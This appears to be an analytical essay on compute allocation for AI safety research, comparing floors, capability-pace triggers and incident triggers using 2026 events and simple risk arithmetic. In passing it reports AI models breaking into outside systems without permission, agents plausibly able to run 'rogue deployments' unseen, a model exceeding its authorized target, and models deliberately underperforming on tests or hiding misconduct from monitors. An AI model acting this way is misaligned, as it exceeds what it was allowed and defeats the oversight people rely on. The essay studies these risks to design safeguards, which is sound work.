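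### What would make waiting right

Gan assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as productive over the takeoff period but doesn't make safety research any more productive. This assumption favors early spending. Gan shows that safety research would have to become more than 3.2 times as productive for a rising safety share to be best, and even that may not be enough.

A second, equally important assumption in Gan's model is that extra chips speed up capability research but not safety research, which depends only on the share it receives, so 5 percent of a huge data center produces no more safety knowledge than 5 percent of a small one. If safety research gained from AI and extra chips exactly as capability research does, Gan's formulas imply that the best safety share would rise at first and fall only later.

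So the case against waiting depends on safety research benefiting less from progress than capability research does. That seems likely, but a company could check by measuring how fast its agents improve at each. If its safety agents were improving as fast as its capability agents, it would have a stronger reason to save some compute for later.

Other changes matter less. If danger continues after the takeoff period, late research becomes more useful, but the share should still fall in Gan's model. Fading knowledge alone doesn't reverse this result. Among the variations Gan's timing formula covers, the ratio of safety to customer compute could rise only when half the knowledge faded and safety productivity also tripled.

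The model leaves out some safety work that nobody can do early. Researchers can't test an AI system for deception before it exists, and the strongest systems arrive last. A company that cut its safety share back to 5 percent halfway through takeoff might lack the compute to test them properly. It would also have to defend that cut just as its systems became most dangerous. A constant share gives up about 7 points of Gan's improvement but avoids both problems.

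Gan also assumes a lab can raise its safety share sevenfold on the first day of the takeoff period. In practice, researchers would need projects, tools and secure environments ready, and someone would have to notice that the period had begun, so there is reason to start earlier. A floor that takes effect now lets researchers learn to use the compute before anyone agrees that AI has fully automated software engineering. A trigger can then raise the share above that floor.

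### Who should give up the compute?

A company can give safety research another percentage point of its compute by taking it from capability research or from serving customers. Taking it from capability research also gives researchers a little longer to learn before each stronger model arrives. At the constant 14.8 percent safety share, Gan finds that a point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

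But it also delays the finished system, so customers lose the benefit of having it sooner. This loss is large if the chips used for capability research can start serving customers as soon as development ends, which would give customers 95 percent of all compute. In that case, taking chips from customers now removes about a third more hazard for each unit of service they lose.

The answer reverses if the freed chips can't serve customers, for example because the company built or leased them for training. The customer share would then stay at 45 percent after development ended, so customers would lose little from a delay, and drawing on capability research would sacrifice about a third less than the alternative. The two sources break even at a customer share of 63.5 percent.

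The size of the shift also matters, because each further chip taken from customers deprives them of more value than the last. Once they have given up about 30 percent of their takeoff-period services, taking chips from capability research instead sacrifices less value, even if every freed chip could serve customers later.

It also slows progress less at any company that already spends more than about 64 percent of its compute on capability research, because cutting that share by one point has little effect there. Anthropic may be above that level, and Gan concludes that it should slow capability work before it rations customers further. But only part of the 73 percent or more of Anthropic's compute spending that doesn't go to paying customers is capability research, so its capability share could be below 64 percent.

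This depends on how quickly extra AI services lose their value to customers, which Gan assumes rather than measures. If the value falls quickly, the labor moved to safety should come from capability research in nearly every case, but if it falls slowly, the labor should come from customer services.

A company could build this into a schedule that raises the safety share in steps. The compute for the first few percentage points, which would be easy to reverse, could come from serving customers, and the compute for the larger steps could come from capability research. A company with finances like Anthropic's should probably take compute from capability research from the start.

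### A third of research, or 25 and 70 percent

Most proposals that name a share set a floor. Bengio and colleagues call for a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, with no trigger. Lifland and colleagues propose floors of 25 percent of all compute for published safety research and 70 percent for outside customers, which the government would adjust as it measured capabilities. The 205-point proposal by ptd combines a jump with a gradual rise.

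We can use Gan's parameters to roughly compare the effects of applying these percentages from the first day of takeoff. For the row on a third of research, we assume that the whole third is safety research and that the extra compute comes from capability research.

| Rule | Capability, safety and customer shares of all compute | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50%, 5%, 45% | 18 months | 75% |
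| A third of research | 37%, 18%, 45% | 20 months | 47% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 50%, 25%, 25% | 18 months | 46% |
| Floors of 25% and 70% | 5%, 25%, 70% | 33 months | 12% |

Reserving a third of research for safety works about as well as reserving 25 percent of all compute. Safety gets less this way, but a slight slowdown in capability research roughly makes up the difference. Customers give up nothing until the takeoff period would have ended. But the real effect could be much smaller, because budgets include salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" covers work that wouldn't reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

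The last two rows give safety the same 25 percent. The difference between 46 and 12 percent comes from the floor for customers, which leaves almost nothing for capability research. A government that adopted only the safety floor would miss most of the benefit of the full proposal.

Unlike the other rules, the two floors also delay the end of takeoff by 15 months, three months longer than the lead Gan assumes over a rival. If the rival faced no such rule, it could finish first.

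The two floors add up to 95 percent of a company's chips, leaving 5 percent for everything else. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7 percent of the chips are idle and another 4 percent check customers' requests for misuse. The idle chips alone exceed the remaining 5 percent, so the floors would have to apply only to chips in use. The government would also have to decide whether misuse checks count as serving customers.

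Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with an even simpler measure, a temporary pause, if dangerous capabilities look close. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Compliance would be very easy to check, but this would leave no compute for safety research. They intend the pause to last only until rules that allow training to resume are ready.

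Companies have so far agreed to less than any of this. In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord sets no minimum compute for safety research, as Gan notes.

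## How would the signals have behaved in 2026, and can they be combined?

Apparently no company adopted a trigger before 2026, so there is no direct evidence from that year of how well one works. But the public record is detailed enough to estimate when each kind of trigger would have fired.

### Five rules

Suppose a company had promised in January 2026 to raise its safety share under one of these rules:

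- Index level. A public model scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- Pace. An outside evaluator concludes that the company's AI progress is running at about twice its earlier rate.
- Date. July 2027 arrives, which is the end of the four-year term that OpenAI set for its compute pledge in 2023.
- Risk. Outside assessors estimate that the company imposes more than a 1 percent existential risk per month.
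- Incident. A model enters another organization's systems without permission.

Anyone writing these rules in December knows how the year went, so the rules probably look better than those a company would have written in advance. The index level is fairly easy to defend. Epoch AI found that the record score had risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137. At that rate, it would reach 160 in about May 2026. But a cautious company might have chosen 155, and ptd would have waited for 205. The incident rule relies most on hindsight, because it describes almost exactly what happened in July.

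| Rule | Would it have fired in 2026? | When the event happened | When the public could know | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 160 | Yes, between spring and late July | On the release of the first model above 160 | When Epoch AI published the score | Short for public models, unknown for internal ones |
| Doubled pace | Yes, on November 5 | Plausibly by July 15 | November 5 | 113 days |
| Date set in 2023 | No | July 2027 | 2023 | None |
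| 1 percent monthly risk | No | Unknown | No assessor published a monthly figure | Unknown |
| Serious incident | Yes, on July 21 | July 11 at OpenAI; January at Anthropic | July 21; September 9 | 10 days; more than seven months |

The index rule has no exact date because a difference of one index point changed the date considerably. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 159 in the spring, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the UK AI Security Institute was testing by late July, scored 162.

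Epoch AI also revises its scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 points and GPT-6 Astra at 166. By October 23, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, and in November ptd gave Astra 169. A revision of that size would put GPT-5.5 Pro above 160 and move the firing date back to spring. At 14 points a year, each point moves the date by about 26 days. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains as a way to get better estimates of uncertainty. A company therefore has to specify whether its trigger uses the first published score or the latest one.

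The pace rule fired late mainly because the measurement took so long. METR thought that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's threshold. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff arrived 28 days after that date, worked for 78 days and published a week after they finished. AP (2026) reported the result the same day. An evaluator already inside the company who updated the estimate monthly could have avoided most of the delay. The word "about" in the rule also mattered, because METR's best estimate was 1.9 and a rule that required a full 2 would not have fired.

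The risk rule could not have fired, whatever the true risk was. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low in February and low in July, but gave no probability for either. Its first assessment across four companies found, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment," in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Lifland and colleagues point out that this assessment also contains no numerical risk estimates. A company with a risk trigger would have had to commission monthly estimates itself, or decide what to do without any.

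The date rule has not fired because its date is still seven months away. A three-year term would, by coincidence, have ended in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in.

A company with the incident rule could have acted on July 19, when OpenAI noticed the break-in. If Anthropic had noticed its own model's January intrusion at once, the rule would have fired about six months earlier. If the rule had instead required $1 billion in damage, it would have fired in October, after the Binance hack. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommends lobbying the US government for a pause if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face one. Jurkovic still treated that as a future possibility in mid-November.

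### Acting on either signal or only on both

The incident rule fired 107 days before the pace rule, so a company that acted on whichever fired first would have acted that much sooner than one that watched only the pace of progress. But watching more signals also produces more false alarms.

Suppose two signals each miss a real danger 30 percent of the time and give a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is no danger. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. A company that acts on either signal misses the danger only if both signals miss it:

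0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

It avoids a false alarm only if neither signal gives one, so its false alarm rate is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

A company that requires both signals misses the danger if either one misses it, which happens 51 percent of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Its false alarm rate is 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). The same arithmetic works for more than two signals.

| When the company acts | Misses | False alarms |
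|---|---|---|
| One signal fires | 30% | 10% |
| Either of two fires | 9% | 19% |
| Both of two fire | 51% | 1% |
| At least two of three fire | 22% | 3% |
| At least two of five fire | 3% | 8% |

With three or five independent signals, a company that waits for any two to fire will have fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a company with one signal. With only two signals, it has to choose which of these to reduce.

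That choice depends on how bad each mistake would be and how likely the danger is. If the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, acting on either signal is better as long as a miss is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easily met when a false alarm means moving 5 percent of compute for six months, which costs about $1 billion at Anthropic's recent spending rate, and a miss could mean losing control of AI.

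Most alarms would still be false, however. At the same 10 percent chance, the danger is real about 35 percent of the time when at least one signal fires and 84 percent of the time when both do. A company could therefore raise its safety share modestly when one signal fires, and wait for the second before taking a much more drastic step, such as stopping capability research.

### Why signals fail together

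Real signals are not independent. If the two signals' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss rises from 9 to about 20 percent, and the either-signal rule's false alarm rate falls from 19 to 14 or 15 percent. With a perfect correlation, the second signal adds nothing.

An index level and a measured speedup are likely to be closely correlated, because both can come from the same scores. Epoch AI builds its index from 41 benchmarks, and METR measured Anthropic's speedup on the company's own version of that index. According to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of the group's work, Anthropic copied Epoch AI's method and added its own benchmarks, but most of its data on about 300 models came from Epoch AI's public set. If those benchmarks reward a skill that matters little in real research, both the models' capability and their rate of improvement will appear higher than they are.

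Some evidence supports this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam found that the gap between forecasts and the length of tasks models complete inside OpenAI widened between June and October. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence also involves tasks with clear answers. Requiring both an index score and a speedup would give a company little protection against this kind of false alarm.

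Both signals can also fail at the same time. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If models run out of hard tasks, their scores level off and the measured pace slows. A model that deliberately does badly on tests would also lower both readings. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, and by having AI auditors check whether the company had trained it to underperform.

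The signals can still differ even though they share data. If the public record had risen 14 points a year from o1-mini's score, it would have reached about 165 in September 2026, close to the 166 that Epoch AI first gave GPT-6 Astra. A company that watched the public index would have seen roughly steady progress while METR was measuring a near doubling inside Anthropic. The two measurements covered different companies and models, and METR's included some models that the public couldn't use. Epoch AI's method is also a problem, because it looks for accelerations by assuming that the pace changed on a single date, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration may be more gradual.

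Incidents provide more independent evidence because they show what models do rather than what they can do. GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework, so a trigger based on that ability would have fired. Yet in a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never went beyond its authorized target. The less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, went beyond its target 48 percent of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But a model that can hide its abilities and its misconduct would go undetected by both capability tests and incident reports.

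### A layered rule

A company can reduce these shared failures by using signals that fail for different reasons. Here is one invented rule, with all percentages as shares of all compute:

- A dated floor. The safety share is at least 10 percent from January 1, 2026.
- A ramp on measured speedup, built in steps. The share rises to 15 percent at a speedup of 1.5, 20 percent at 2 and 25 percent at 2.5.
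- An incident clause. If a model enters an outside organization's systems, the company takes the next step immediately instead of waiting for the speedup to reach it. This can happen only once in six months, and the step lapses after six months if the speedup still hasn't reached it.

The company has 30 days to make each change and uses the highest central estimate of speedup that it or an outside evaluator has published.

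Anthropic is the best company to try this on, because it has both a measured speedup and incidents of its own. Its safety share would have started the year at 10 percent. On July 24, it found that its models had entered outside systems, so it would have moved to 15 percent by August 23. In late September, its report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz, but the company would already have taken the step to 15 percent. METR's estimate of 1.9 in November would not have changed the share.

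Without the incident clause, Anthropic would have reached 15 percent about two months later, in late October. The next table shows estimates of how much each part would have added to Anthropic's safety research. The estimates use Gan's formula for how safety learning grows with the safety share, and assume that the company would otherwise have given safety 5 percent.

| Parts in force during 2026 | Extra safety knowledge, in months of research at a 5 percent share |
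|---|---|
| Speedup steps only | 0.8 |
| Floor only | 2.5 |
| Floor and speedup steps | 2.8 |
| Floor, speedup steps and incident clause | 3.2 |

The floor contributes most because it applied all year, while the other parts took effect only in the second half. That could change in 2027. If the speedup reached 2.5, the steps would add about twice as much each month as the floor does.

The parts also protect against different failures. If the company's forecast was wrong and AI research sped up early, the steps would raise the share above the floor. If an evaluator lost access or took months to publish, an incident could still raise it. And if the benchmarks showed nothing and nobody noticed an incident, the company would still be doing twice as much safety research as before, though ten percent may be far too little in that case. A company that relied on either of the other signals alone would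 have stayed at 5 percent.

Reporting an incident also costs a company less if the incident only brings an increase forward. Moving to 15 percent two months early would have cost Anthropic about $360 million at its July–September spending rate, compared with $1 billion for a separate six-month increase of the same size. The company would therefore have less reason to avoid searching for incidents.

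### More parts, more disputes

The layered rule must specify a signal, a level, an action and a decider for each of its three parts, and how the parts interact. Several disputes about these details would have arisen in 2026.

Anthropic found its January intrusion in August, so someone would have had to decide whether it counted as a new incident or as part of the earlier discovery. The six-month limit settles that question here, but it would also prevent a second, unrelated incident from raising the share. Anthropic might have argued that the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's problem, although the break-in was evidence that similar models could do the same thing.

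The most expensive dispute would have come on November 10, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace, based partly on models it had yet to build. Counting that declaration as a speedup of 2 would have raised the safety share from 15 to 20 percent, a difference of about $500 million a quarter. The share would not have changed if only measurements counted. A default would help, such as using the higher share until an outside panel decides.

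A longer rule is also harder for employees and journalists to remember, and managers may start to treat the floor as the normal share and every increase as an exception to contest. But one system of verified compute disclosures is enough to check all three parts, because they all change the same number. Lifland considers such disclosures necessary for nearly every pacing proposal.

### Combinations that people have proposed

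No published proposal appears to combine a date, a measured speedup and incidents to set the safety share. The closest is the plan by Lifland and colleagues, but it mostly uses its signals one after another. Capability measurements would adjust the minimum safety share first, and a limit on risk would follow once assessors were ready. The risk estimate would be a weighted average of several assessors' figures, with the same weights for every company, so that no single assessor could decide the outcome.

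They also give a reason not to rely on a floor or cap alone. Most of the extra time from a fixed percentage comes while AI is still relatively weak, but they care most about slowing down later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with alignment. Gan's model supports spending on safety early. A company unsure which view is right has a reason to combine an early floor with later increases.

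In August, they recommended choosing either minimum compute shares or a limit on which models may do AI research. But by late November, elifland and romeo preferred, politics aside, to combine the limit on models with a cap on research compute.

Anthropic's policy already combines signals, though not to set a safety share. Under it, a company reaches the automated research threshold with either a model that can replace its researchers or a dramatic acceleration, but the acceleration must meet three conditions at once. If assessors had a 30 percent chance of overlooking each condition when it held, and their errors were independent, they would recognize a real acceleration only about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%).

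A company could instead weigh all the evidence as it arrives and adjust its pace without having set a rule beforehand. Lifland calls this quasi-conditional pacing. It avoids arguments over a rule's wording and can account for unanticipated evidence. But managers who would lose compute for their own projects could then decide each time whether the evidence was strong enough.
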